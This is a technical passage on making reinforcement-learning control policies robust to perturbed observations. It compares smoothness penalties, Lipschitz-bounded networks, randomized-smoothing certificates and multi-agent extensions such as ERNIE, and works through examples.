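The large gains occur where plain training did badly. Plain DDPG earned 1,487 on Ant, where plain PPO earns more than 5,000. Humanoid is hard to train because it has 376 inputs. In these cases the penalty probably corrects errors in the learned policy, which fits the argument in the previous section. The largest loss occurs on HalfCheetah in the 2021 results, where plain training did best.

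SA-PPO lost less clean reward on HalfCheetah in the 2025 results than in 2021, only 5 per cent, but it was also less robust, with a worst-case reward of 1,443 compared with 3,028. The two studies probably struck different balances between clean reward and robustness. The loss was also smaller partly because the plain PPO baseline was weaker, earning 5,048 in 2025 and 7,117 in 2021. On Ant, by contrast, the 2025 agent lost almost no clean reward and was nearly as robust as the 2021 agent.

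Results depend heavily on the penalty weight. SA-PPO can match or beat plain PPO on Hopper without attacks, but the largest weight that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2021 cut clean reward there to 1,436. *RobustRLlib* combines ATLA with the penalty, using a weight of 0.3 on Hopper and 0.03 on HalfCheetah. A lower weight makes sense on HalfCheetah because the radius is twice as large, which makes the KL penalty about four times as large for the same policy.

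Whether a loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. With the 2021 figures for HalfCheetah, SA-PPO has the higher average reward only if the strongest attack is present in more than 49 per cent of episodes. With the 2025 figures, the threshold is 14 per cent.

The case for the penalty is weaker for ordinary sensor noise. In a 2021 study with random errors no larger than the attack radius, SA-PPO beat plain PPO on Hopper and Walker2d but lost on Ant and HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah it earned 3,619 against PPO's 5,486. In a 2025 study it won on Walker2d and HalfCheetah and lost slightly on Hopper and Ant. Walker2d is the only one of the four robots on which the penalty helped in both studies.

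## Other ways to make a policy smooth

Several other methods limit how sharply a policy responds to changes in its observations, and most need no search for the worst perturbation. They differ in what they limit and in what they can guarantee about the trained policy.

| Method | What it limits | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial penalty | Largest output change found within $\varepsilon$ of training observations | Nothing, unless convex relaxation supplies an upper bound |
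| Penalty on random nearby inputs | Typical output change near training observations | Nothing |
| Penalty on successive actions | Change in action from one step to the next | Nothing |
| Gradient penalty | Average slope at training observations | Nothing |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | Slope everywhere | A limit on the output change for any perturbation |
| Noise added to observations | Effect of all perturbations in an episode together | A lower bound on return, with high confidence |

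### Smooth in the observation or smooth over time

A policy is smooth in the observation if similar observations lead to similar actions. It is smooth over time if its action changes little from one step to the next. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, write the two conditions as

$$d(\pi(o_t),\pi(\tilde o)) \le K\,d(o_t,\tilde o) \qquad\text{and}\qquad d(\pi(o_t),\pi(o_{t+1})) \le K,$$

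where $\tilde o$ is an observation similar to $o_t$. The condition over time depends on how the observations change during a run as well as on the policy.

A policy can be smooth in the observation without being smooth over time, and vice versa. The traffic controller that gives $20+2q$ seconds of green has a Lipschitz constant of 2, but if the queue jumps from 5 cars to 25, the green time jumps by 40 seconds. The steep controller is perfectly smooth over time while the queue stays at nine, giving 20 seconds every time, but one miscount triples the green time. Smoothness in the observation guarantees smoothness over time only when the observations change slowly. If the observation changes by at most $c$ in a step, a policy with Lipschitz constant $L$ changes its action by at most $Lc$.

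Papers on jerky robot motion mostly measure smoothness over time, because rapidly changing commands wear out parts and real motors cannot follow them. Kwak and Hwang split the sequence of actions into frequencies and calculate

$$\frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i,$$

where $M_i$ is the amplitude at frequency $f_i$ and $f_s$ is the sampling frequency. A low score means little rapid oscillation. It does not tell how far the action would move if a sensor were wrong.

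Suppose a robot uses a low-pass filter that sets each command to 0.9 times the previous command plus 0.1 times the policy's new output. A sensor error that lasts one step moves the command by a tenth of the change it causes in the policy's output, but an error that persists eventually moves the command by the full change. The filter therefore offers little protection against an adversary that shifts the observation the same way at every step.

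CAPS, a method from 2021, penalises both kinds of change:

$$\lambda_T\,D(\pi(o_t),\pi(o_{t+1})) + \lambda_S\,D(\pi(o_t),\pi(\tilde o_t)),$$

with $\tilde o_t$ drawn from a Gaussian around $o_t$. The first term also discourages changes that the task requires, such as sudden braking. A successor, Grad-CAPS, instead penalises

$$\left\|\frac{v_t-v_{t-1}}{\tanh(v_t+v_{t-1})+c}\right\|^2,$$

where $v_t=a_{t+1}-a_t$ is the change in action from step $t$ to the next and $c$ is a small constant. The numerator is zero when the action changes at a steady rate, so a ramp costs nothing. An action that alternates between two values has a denominator of only $c$ and a very large penalty.

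Kwak and Hwang combine the Grad-CAPS term with one that compares each action with a prediction made from the previous observation. With PPO on Hopper, their method cut the oscillation score from 1.709 to 0.179, while the return fell from 2,902 to 2,691. On Walker2d, the score fell from 1.764 to 0.345 and the return rose from 2,654 to 3,128. Most of the reduction came from the Grad-CAPS term, which alone gave scores of 0.241 on Hopper and 0.541 on Walker2d.

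### Random nearby inputs

The Gaussian samples in CAPS can miss the worst direction, as random noise generally does. L2C2, a method that Kobayashi published in 2022, also samples at random, but it takes the size of the neighbourhood from the agent's own experience:

$$\tilde o_i = o_{t,i} + u_i\,(o_{t+1,i}-o_{t,i}), \qquad u_i \text{ uniform between } -1 \text{ and } 1.$$

L2C2 needs no perturbation radius and allows larger perturbations to sensors that vary quickly. But how fast a reading changes is a poor guide to its error. If the queue stays at nine cars, L2C2 perturbs nothing and leaves the steep controller unchanged.

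In Kwak and Hwang's tests with PPO on Hopper, L2C2 lowered the oscillation score by 21 per cent, against 84 per cent for CAPS. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) traces this weakness to three choices in the original implementation.

The weights were almost always near their minimum. L2C2 multiplies the divergence at each sample by

$$w = \frac{\lambda}{\|u\|_\infty+\nu},$$

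so that nearby samples count more. Kobayashi and Yamanaka set $\lambda$ and $\nu$ to keep $w$ between 0.0001 and 0.01. With 30 inputs, however, the largest $|u_i|$ averages 0.97, and the chance that it is below 0.5 is about one in a billion. Practically every sample therefore gets a weight close to 0.0001. The new version raises $\|u\|_\infty$ to a power that grows with the number of inputs, which is about 27 here. The intended average weight is 0.001. The derivation uses an approximation that is rough at these settings, and the exact average is about 0.0004, still four times the old one.

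The divergence also stopped responding when it was large. L2C2 used the squared Hellinger distance, which cannot exceed 1. For two Gaussian policies whose means differ by $\Delta$, it equals $1-\exp(-\Delta^2/8\sigma^2)$. At $\Delta = 8\sigma$ this is 0.9997, and its slope is about 300 times smaller than at $\Delta=\sigma$, so training barely corrects the sharpest changes. KL divergence has no such ceiling. Kobayashi and Yamanaka estimate it from a sampled action $a$ as

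$$\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}+\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}-1,$$

which is never negative, even for a single sample. Here $p$ is the policy's output at the perturbed observation and $q$ its output at the true one.

Finally, the original averaged the penalty over each batch, which gave sharp and smooth points equal priority. The replacement is

$$T\log\sum_i \exp(w_i\ell_i/T),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the divergence at sample $i$ and $T$ is the batch average of $w_i\ell_i$, held constant. If four samples have weighted penalties of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last receives 71 per cent of the gradient weight instead of 25. This emphasises the worst observations in a batch, but the perturbation at each one is still random, so the method remains weaker than a search for the worst perturbation.

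Kobayashi and Yamanaka trained 20 policies per setting on a double pendulum, Hopper and a 15-segment Swimmer, using two learning algorithms. They tested each policy for 100 episodes with Gaussian sensor noise of standard deviation 0.01. The new version made actions smoother in all six combinations of task and algorithm, and raised the return in five. Adding any one correction to the original didn't help much, but removing any one from the new version made it markedly worse. On Ant, where the reward depends on speed, stronger smoothing lowered the return.

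They also tested the method on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, over ten trials of six velocity commands. The smoothed policy followed the commands about as accurately as the ordinary one, but it moved the joints more smoothly and used less energy. When the pauses between commands were removed and the sideways speed was doubled, the ordinary policy fell while the smoothed one stayed upright. The smoothness scores in the simulations were squared differences between successive actions, so they too measure smoothness over time.

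### Penalties on the input gradient

A gradient penalty acts on the slope of the policy at the observation itself, so it needs no nearby sample. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, maximise

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o,a}\big[\|\nabla_o\log\pi(a\,|\,o)\|_2^2\big],$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return. They start from a limit on the largest gradient over all states and actions, then replace the maximum with an average over training data. The replacement is necessary for a Gaussian policy, because the gradient grows without limit as the sampled action moves away from the mean. It also removes the guarantee that the name "Lipschitz-constrained" suggests.

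For a Gaussian policy with fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the average over actions is exactly $\|J_\mu\|_F^2/\sigma^2$, where $J_\mu$ is the Jacobian of the mean action. Up to a constant factor, this is the penalty on random perturbations of very small radius, so it too can give little weight to the most sensitive direction. In the linear policy that triples one input and leaves ninety-nine others unchanged, the sensitive input accounts for only 8 per cent of the penalty. The penalty also misses steep slopes slightly away from the state where the Jacobian is evaluated.

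Chen and colleagues trained humanoid robots to walk and measured jitter, the third derivative of the action over time. They penalised the policy's gradient with respect to its current and past observations, which lowered jitter from 42.19 to 3.21, compared with 5.74 for rewards that discourage abrupt motion and 7.86 for a low-pass filter. Penalising only the gradient with respect to the current observation left jitter at 7.16. With the full penalty, the return from following velocity commands fell from 28.87 to 26.03. A penalty weight five times larger reduced jitter to 0.17, but the return fell to 16.11 and the joints hardly moved. Real robots of several designs walked on smooth, soft and rough ground using the main policies.

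The same penalty is still in use for humanoids, for example in *DAMP* (2026), which adds it to PPO. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, adapt the idea to control how stiffly a robot resists a push. Their policy sets target joint positions, and a low-level controller with gain $K_p$ pulls the joints towards them. The resulting stiffness is

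$$K_{\text{eq}} = K_p(I-\alpha J_\pi),$$

where $J_\pi$ is the Jacobian of the policy with respect to joint positions and $\alpha$ scales its actions. Training penalises stiffness above a chosen limit. (For a single joint, the printed constraint actually limits stiffness to the square root of the intended value.)

Under this formula, a smooth policy does not necessarily make a robot gentle. For a joint with $K_p=100$ and $\alpha=0.25$, a policy that ignores the joint's position has $J_\pi=0$ and gives a stiffness of 100. Halving the stiffness requires $J_\pi=2$, which means the target moves with the joint when something pushes it. The softer robot therefore has a more sensitive policy, so an error in the joint sensor affects its actions more.

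In simulated walking, an ordinary Lipschitz penalty lowered action jitter by 15 per cent but raised jitter in the joints' velocities by 4 per cent. The stiffness penalty lowered action jitter by 23 to 27 per cent, depending on the settings, but raised joint-velocity jitter by 10 to 21 per cent. Results for the ordinary penalty varied very widely, but the averages suggest that smoother commands do not always produce smoother motion.

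### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Some methods build the limit into the network. A layer with weight matrix $W$ stretches the difference between two inputs by at most its norm $\|W\|$, and the usual ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, never stretch it. A network with $M$ layers therefore satisfies

$$L \le \prod_{i=1}^{M}\|W_i\|.$$

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest stretching factor, $W=\widetilde W/\|\widetilde W\|_2$, so the product of these factors across the normalised matrices is 1. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses it in place of the gradient penalty, which needs second derivatives that take a lot of computation.

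The product can be far above the true constant. Consider the two-layer network $f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$ with

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has norm 10, so the bound is 100. But the first layer multiplies $x_1$ by 10 and the second divides it by 10, while $x_2$ is divided first and then multiplied. The network computes $(\max(x_1,0),\max(x_2,0))$, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound is loose because it multiplies the largest stretch in each layer, although no input is stretched by 10 in both.

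Rescaling the units fixes this example, since two identity matrices give the same function and a bound of 1. But rescaling cannot always help. The function $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its two layers each have norm $\sqrt2$, so the bound is 2. The bound is too large because the product of norms includes both units, although only one is active at a time. Composing ten copies still gives $|x|$, but the bound grows to $2^{10}=1{,}024$.

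*Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter* (2024) obtains a much tighter estimate with semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation. A network can also be designed to have a known Lipschitz constant. *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021) uses weight matrices that preserve lengths and units that only sort their inputs, so the network's constant is exactly 1 before the output is rescaled.

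### Copying an expert with a bounded network

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, apply the product bound to behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. Each layer has a trainable limit $c_i$:

$$\widehat W_i=W_i\,\frac{\mathrm{softplus}(c_i)}{\|W_i\|_\infty},\qquad \text{penalty}=\lambda\max\Big(\prod_i\mathrm{softplus}(c_i)-L_{\text{target}},\,0\Big).$$

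Softplus, $\log(1+e^c)$, keeps the limits positive. The penalty disappears once the product reaches the target, so training does not make the policy smoother than requested.

The table gives the clean reward, followed by the lowest average reward under random errors, Robust Sarsa and a trained network that maximises the change in action. The perturbation radius was 0.03 on the robots and 0.10 on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart.

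| Task | Ordinary cloning | Cloning with SR²L | Global Lipschitz penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,340 / 889 | 3,182 / 873 | 3,330 / 1,094 |
| Walker2d | 4,378 / 1,394 | 4,418 / 1,379 | 4,370 / 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5,399 / 2,348 | 5,449 / 2,430 | 5,313 / 3,548 |
| CartPole | 483 / 186 | 440 / 177 | 473 / 207 |

The global penalty gave the best worst-case reward on every task and lowered clean reward by at most 2 per cent. SR²L hardly helped, possibly because it smooths the policy only near the expert's recorded states, which a copy soon leaves once it makes mistakes. The results varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 1,500 on Walker2d, and each method had only four training runs. An adversary trained to lower the reward might also have found worse perturbations.

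Wu and colleagues prove that the loss in return is at most $\alpha L\varepsilon$. For a deterministic policy,

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(L_r+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}L_P}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $L_r$ and $L_P$ measure how smoothly the rewards and transition probabilities change. But $L_P$ is infinite in a deterministic simulator, so the theorem guarantees nothing about return on the three robots. On CartPole, a network at its target constant of 10 could change the action probabilities by a total variation of up to 2 according to the bound, when the largest possible value is 1.

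The method still guarantees a limit on how much the actions can change, but this limit can also be weak. With Hopper's target of 50, a perturbation of 0.03 could change each action component by 1.5, out of a range of 2. The measured robustness is better evidence for the method than its certificate.

### Certifying the chosen action

A bounded network is more useful when the agent chooses from a short list of actions. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, give each action a score with a network called SortRL. Unit $k$ in a layer computes

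$$x_k^{\text{new}}=\sum_i(1-\rho)\rho^{\,i-1}\,\big[\mathrm{sort}(|x+b_k|)\big]_i,$$

where the sort runs from largest to smallest, $b_k$ is a vector of trainable offsets and $\rho$ is a fixed number below 1. The weights are positive and add up to less than 1, so no output can change by more than the largest change in any input. The whole network therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

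If every input changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the best action's score falls by at most $\varepsilon$ and any other rises by at most $\varepsilon$. The chosen action therefore stays the same if the gap between the two highest scores exceeds $2\varepsilon$. With scores of 0.50 and 0.44, no perturbation below 0.03 can change it. Limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 does not by itself rule out any policy with Lipschitz scores, because dividing all scores by the same positive number leaves the choice unchanged. But the gap must shrink to zero wherever the policy switches actions, so no certificate covers observations close to a switch.

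Training this network directly with reinforcement learning is unstable, so Nie and colleagues first train an ordinary policy, then teach SortRL to copy it with a wide gap between action scores. On the Atari game RoadRunner, SortRL scored 40,905 under a ten-step gradient attack with a radius of 5/255, compared with 31,545 for the best earlier method and 3,350 for a DQN with Zhang and colleagues' penalty. At a radius of 1/255, SortRL's certificate covered 99.98 per cent of actions, compared with 60.2 per cent for the penalised DQN. Unlike the scores at the larger radius, the certificate does not depend on the strength of the attack used.

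Song, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *LipsNet*, let the limit vary between states. (Wu and colleagues use the same name for their different network.) LipsNet divides the output of an ordinary network $f$ by the size of its Jacobian and multiplies it by a learned limit:

$$\pi(o)=K(o)\,\frac{f(o)}{\|J_f(o)\|+c}.$$

With ReLU units, $J_f$ is constant within each linear piece of the network, so for a fixed $K$ the slope there is at most $K$. But at the border between pieces, $J_f$ can change abruptly and the output can jump, so the formula does not guarantee this bound globally. Computing the Jacobian at every decision also slows the controller. In Kwak and Hwang's tests with another algorithm, soft actor-critic, LipsNet barely changed the oscillation score on Hopper, from 0.856 to 0.838, and raised it on Walker2d from 0.823 to 0.915. Adding their own penalty lowered the scores to 0.381 and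 0.485.

### Certificates from random noise

Deliberately adding noise to the observations can guarantee a level of return without any limit on the network. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, replace a policy $\pi$ with

$$\bar\pi(\cdot\,|\,o_t)=\pi(\cdot\,|\,o_t+z_t),\qquad z_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_o^2 I),$$

and draw fresh noise at every step, in training and in use. A small perturbation is then hard to distinguish from the noise. Even a policy that jumps between actions becomes smooth on average, because a perturbation $\delta$ can change its action probabilities by a total variation of at most $2\Phi(\|\delta\|_2/2\sigma_o)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

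The guarantee concerns the whole episode. Let $p$ be the probability that the smoothed agent reaches a chosen return without an attack, and let $B$ limit all perturbations together, so that $\sqrt{\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2^2}\le B$. Under any such attack, the probability of reaching that return is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma_o\big).$$

Suppose an agent wins a round of a game with probability 0.95 when $\sigma_o=0.2$, and an attacker can shift each of 100 observations by 0.02. Then $B=0.02\sqrt{100}=0.2$, and the agent still wins with probability at least 0.74. A step-by-step argument would give no guarantee, because each shift can change the action with probability 0.04, so over 100 steps the attacked run could differ from the clean one with probability 0.98. The theorem gives a stronger bound because the combined effect of the shifts, measured against the noise, grows only with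 the square root of their number.

The proof has to cover an attacker who watches the game and adapts. Kumar and colleagues show that, in the worst case over all tasks and policies, such an attacker can do no more harm than one who uses the whole budget on the first input. The problem then reduces to comparing two Gaussians whose centres are $B$ apart. Some tasks attain the resulting bound exactly, so it can't be improved without further assumptions.

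In practice, $p$ has to be estimated, so Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes per task and used a 95 per cent confidence limit. On CartPole and a one-round version of Pong, the average return guaranteed under any attack within the budget was higher than what an undefended agent earned under an actual attack. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later bounded the average return directly by optimisation instead of working from these probabilities.

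The guarantee is of little use unless the agent performs well on noisy observations. Doubling $\sigma_o$ to 0.4 in the example would raise the guaranteed probability to 0.87 if the agent still won 95 per cent of rounds, but lower it to 0.57 if the agent won only 75 per cent. Long episodes make a useful guarantee even harder to obtain. With the original noise and 400 steps instead of 100, $B$ doubles and the guarantee falls from 0.74 to 0.36. Kumar and colleagues found this problem in a full game of Pong, where their certificates did not scale with the length of the game.

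## Extending the penalty to teams of agents

ERNIE gives each agent in a team its own smoothness penalty. Agent $n$ has a policy with parameters $\theta_n$ and receives a local observation $o_n$. Bukharin and colleagues add all the penalties to the team's loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{o_n}\big[R(o_n;\theta_n)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the team's expected return rises, and $R$ is the same penalty as for a single agent. Each inner maximisation perturbs one agent's observation by at most $\varepsilon$. If the agents have separate networks, the gradient for $\theta_n$ contains only agent $n$'s penalty, so computing it does not require teammates' policies. The extra computation grows in proportion to the number of agents.

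With KL divergence, this sum equals the single-agent penalty for the team's joint policy. When agents choose actions independently given their observations, their joint KL divergence is the sum of their individual divergences. The worst perturbation for the team therefore combines the worst perturbations for each agent. Squared distances between deterministic actions also add up this way, but unsquared distances do not.

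A penalty summed over agents ignores how their changes combine. If two cars in neighbouring lanes both drift half a metre to the left, they stay apart, but if each drifts half a metre towards the other, they may collide. The penalty is the same in both cases.

### Where the penalty enters

Bukharin and colleagues apply ERNIE to four existing algorithms.

| Algorithm | How each agent acts | What the penalty compares |
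|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | Samples from its action probabilities | Action probabilities, by KL divergence |
| COMA | Samples from its action probabilities | Action probabilities, by KL divergence |
| MADDPG | Takes the one action its actor outputs | Actions, by distance |
| QCOMBO | Takes the action with the highest individual value | Action values, by distance |

MAPPO and MADDPG are the multi-agent versions of PPO and DDPG. MADDPG and COMA both train a central critic that receives the full state and the joint action, but the penalty applies only to the actors. COMA's critic also estimates each agent's contribution by subtracting from $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ the average value over that agent's possible actions, with the teammates' actions held fixed.

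QCOMBO learns a value function $Q^n(o_n,a_n)$ for each agent and a global value function $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ for the team. A consistency term, $\tfrac12\big(Q-\sum_n Q^n\big)^2$, pulls the global value and the sum of the individual values together. ERNIE penalises the individual functions because the agents use them to choose actions. As with the penalised critic in single-agent training, a small change in values can still switch the chosen action when two actions are nearly tied.

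*A Robust Mean-Field Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Perturbations on Agent States* instead uses the cross-entropy between an agent's action probabilities with and without the perturbation. Cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus the entropy of the unperturbed policy, so minimising it also makes the agents' actions less random, unless training holds the unperturbed output fixed.

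### Learning at the same time

Agents that learn at the same time keep changing the problem their teammates are trying to solve. Suppose two traffic lights feed a road that works best with ten cars a minute, and each releases four. Each light learns as if the other will stay the same, so both increase their flow by two and the road receives twelve. Both then cut back by two, and the total returns to eight. Smaller updates would dampen this oscillation, but each agent's experience would still go out of date as its teammates learned.

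The smoothness penalty adds another source of instability, because the worst perturbation can jump when the policy barely changes. For example, a linear policy might multiply its two inputs by 1.01 and 1.00. The worst perturbation changes the first input, so the penalty reduces the first weight. Once that weight falls to 0.99, the worst perturbation switches to the second input and the penalty reduces the second weight instead. Bukharin and colleagues found that training with the penalty could be quite unstable. They hypothesise that this uneven penalty greatly amplifies the instability of simultaneous learning, and they address it with leader-and-follower training, which the next section explains.

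*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trains robots to cross a grid without colliding, using PPO with a worst-case penalty and a second penalty on random perturbations. The attacks on its training inputs target a frozen policy from earlier training, so they do not shift with every update. But the worst perturbation for the frozen policy may have little effect on the current one. The method also lets the robots learn the task on clean observations before it introduces the smoothness constraint.

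### How the loss bound grows

Bukharin and colleagues state that their single-agent theory applies to teams "without any change". This is formally correct, because a team can be treated as one agent with a joint state and a joint action. But the Lipschitz constant in the theorems is then that of the joint policy, whereas ERNIE smooths each agent's policy separately.

For agents that act independently, the two are linked by

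$$\Big\|\prod_n \pi_n(\cdot\,|\,o_n+\delta_n)-\prod_n \pi_n(\cdot\,|\,o_n)\Big\|_1 \le \sum_n \big\|\pi_n(\cdot\,|\,o_n+\delta_n)-\pi_n(\cdot\,|\,o_n)\big\|_1 \le NL\varepsilon,$$

where $L$ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any agent. To prove this, perturb one agent at a time. Each step changes the joint distribution by exactly that agent's own change, because the other agents' probabilities sum to one. The tightened bound on lost return, $L\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ for one agent, therefore becomes

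$$\frac{NL\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $L=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\gamma=0.9$ and team rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 0.5 if one agent receives wrong observations and 15 if thirty do. The largest possible loss is 20, so the bound gives no information for forty agents or more. Keeping the bound at 0.5 for thirty agents would require each policy to be thirty times smoother.

Losses can grow this fast in some tasks. Suppose a formation of drones earns 1 per step until any drone makes a mistake, and −1 per step forever after. With exact observations no drone makes a mistake, but with noise each one does so independently with probability 0.0025 per step, the most that $L\varepsilon=0.005$ allows. With one drone, noise lowers the expected return by 0.49. With thirty, the chance of at least one mistake is 7.2 per cent per step, and the expected return falls by 8.8.

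At the other extreme, thirty traffic lights in thirty separate towns might share the average of their rewards. No light affects another, so the average loss is at most 0.5, although the general bound is still 15. Most real teams lie between these extremes, since a wrong decision at one crossroads affects nearby lights more than distant ones.

A limit on KL divergence gives a tighter bound than a limit on $L$ alone. If each agent's worst KL divergence is at most $k$, the joint divergence is at most $Nk$, and the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{Nk/2}$. The bound on lost return then grows with $\sqrt N$. For $k=0.0000125$, the bound is again 0.5 for one agent, but only 2.7 for thirty. The drones exceed this limit, since each one's KL divergence is at least 0.0025, or 200 times $k$.

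### Near-optimal smooth policies for a team

The theorem that a smooth policy can be nearly optimal also depends on the size of the team. Its policy is a softmax over $Q^*$, and $N$ agents with $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions each have $|\mathcal{A}|^N$ joint actions. For a loss of $\kappa$ per decision, the printed bound on the joint policy's Lipschitz constant becomes

$$\frac{|\mathcal{A}|^N\,N\log|\mathcal{A}|\;L_Q}{\kappa},$$

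while the repaired proof gives $N\log|\mathcal{A}|\,L_Q/\kappa$. The table shows both for agents with two actions, in multiples of $L_Q/\kappa$.

| Agents | Joint actions | Printed bound | Repaired bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 44 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7,098 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 22 billion | 20.8 |

The repair removes the exponential growth, but the softmax over the joint $Q^*$ is still a centralised policy. It uses the full state and can coordinate the agents' random choices, whereas ERNIE's agents act separately on local observations.

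Suppose two robots must cover a left and a right landmark, and sending both to the same landmark earns a very low reward. When a number $x$ is negative, robot A should go left and robot B right, and when $x$ is positive they should swap. At $x=0$ the joint softmax picks each of the two good assignments about half the time and almost never sends both robots to the same landmark.

Independent robots cannot match this, even if both observe $x$ exactly. Let $a$ and $b$ be their probabilities of going left. As $x$ rises, $a$ must fall from 1 to 0 and $b$ must rise from 0 to 1. If both change continuously, they are equal at some value of $x$, where the robots choose the same landmark with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$, which is at least one half. Keeping fixed roles would avoid the problem and be perfectly smooth, but the robots would lose reward whenever $x$ strongly favours the other assignment.

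Local observations can widen the gap. If only robot A observes $x$ and the robots cannot communicate, robot B cannot know when to swap. The theorem therefore does not show that decentralised agents can be both smooth and nearly optimal.

It does carry over when the joint value is a sum of individual values, $Q^*(s,\mathbf{a})=\sum_n Q^n(o_n,a_n)$. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the joint softmax splits into one softmax per agent, each of which needs only that agent's observation. QCOMBO's consistency term pushes the learned values towards this form. But no such sum can represent the joint value in the landmark task, because each robot's best choice depends on the other's.

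### Teammates that act wrongly

An agent may also take a wrong action because of a fault or because an attacker controls it. For this case Bukharin and colleagues propose a separate penalty, ERNIE-A, on the change in the joint $Q$ when up to $m$ agents change their actions:

$$R^A(s,\mathbf{a})=\max_{d(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{a}')\le m}\big(Q(s,\mathbf{a})-Q(s,\mathbf{a}')\big)^2.$$

Here $d$ counts the agents whose actions differ. The aim is a team whose performance does not depend too much on a few members. For continuous actions, one can limit the size of the change instead of counting agents, and use projected gradient ascent to find the worst case.

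With discrete actions, checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Thirty agents with five actions each have 266,920 alternative joint actions that differ for at most three agents. ERNIE-A uses a greedy search instead:

1. Try every action for every agent, one agent at a time.
2. Keep the change that moves $Q$ furthest from its original value.
3. Repeat from the new joint action until $m$ rounds are complete.

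This takes about $|\mathcal{A}|\cdot N\cdot m$ evaluations of $Q$, or 450 in the example.

The greedy search can miss the worst combination. Suppose traffic lights B and C control two exits from the same district, so if one fails, cars can leave by the other. Light A controls a separate road. Each light has one alternative action, and $m=2$.

| Lights that change | Joint $Q$ | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
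| None | 10 | 0 |
| A | 7 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 1 |
| A and B | 6 | 16 |
| A and C | 6 | 16 |
| B and C | 0 | 100 |

The first round selects A, since it causes the largest single change. The second round adds B or C and returns a penalty of 16. The search never tries B and C together, so it misses the true penalty of 100. Bukharin and colleagues used $m=1$ in their experiments and found it sufficient. With $m=1$ the search is exact, but the penalty ignores harm that occurs only when two agents fail together.

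A more basic problem is that ERNIE-A changes only the estimate of the harm. Suppose a wrong action lowers the true return by 5, and the critic's estimate $q$ minimises $(q-5)^2+\lambda q^2$. Then $q=5/(1+\lambda)$, which is 4 for $\lambda=0.25$, although the action still lowers the true return by 5. ERNIE-A can therefore help only if the policies learn different behaviour from the altered values. In QCOMBO, the altered values can affect behaviour through the consistency term, which links the global value to the individual values on which the agents act.

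Too much flattening would also remove information the agents need. COMA learns from how $Q$ differs when one agent changes its action, and ERNIE-A shrinks these same differences when $m=1$. Because the penalty squares the differences, it also penalises changes that would improve the team's return as much as those that would lower it.

### Adversaries as players

Another approach treats the source of the observation errors as an adversarial player. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023) defines a game in which each agent has its own adversary. Like the adversary in an SA-MDP, it perturbs observations within $\varepsilon$ to lower its agent's return.

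He and colleagues look for a robust equilibrium, in which none of the $2N$ players can gain in any state by changing only its own policy. Write $\rho_n$ for the policy of agent $n$'s adversary and stars for equilibrium policies. With all other players at equilibrium, every state must satisfy

$$V_n(\pi_n,\rho_n^*)\;\le\;V_n(\pi_n^*,\rho_n^*)\;\le\;V_n(\pi_n^*,\rho_n)$$

for every alternative $\pi_n$ and $\rho_n$. The alternative would be a maximin solution, which maximises the return under the worst attack. He and colleagues prefer an equilibrium because it also makes sense for agents with different rewards. Yet their existence theorem assumes that all agents share one reward, which is the case where they consider maximin natural. It also assumes bounded rewards, finitely many states and actions, and a one-to-one match between the adversary's actions and the observations it can show.

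These assumptions do not guarantee a robust equilibrium. The three-state example of Zhang and colleagues satisfies all of them with a single agent but has no such equilibrium. At an equilibrium, no other policy could earn more against $\rho^*$, so none could earn more against its own strongest adversary. The equilibrium policy would therefore be the best under attack, whatever the starting state, and Zhang and colleagues proved that their example has no such policy. The Bellman equation behind the theorem allows a different best policy for each true state, but an agent that cannot tell the states apart must use one policy for all of them.

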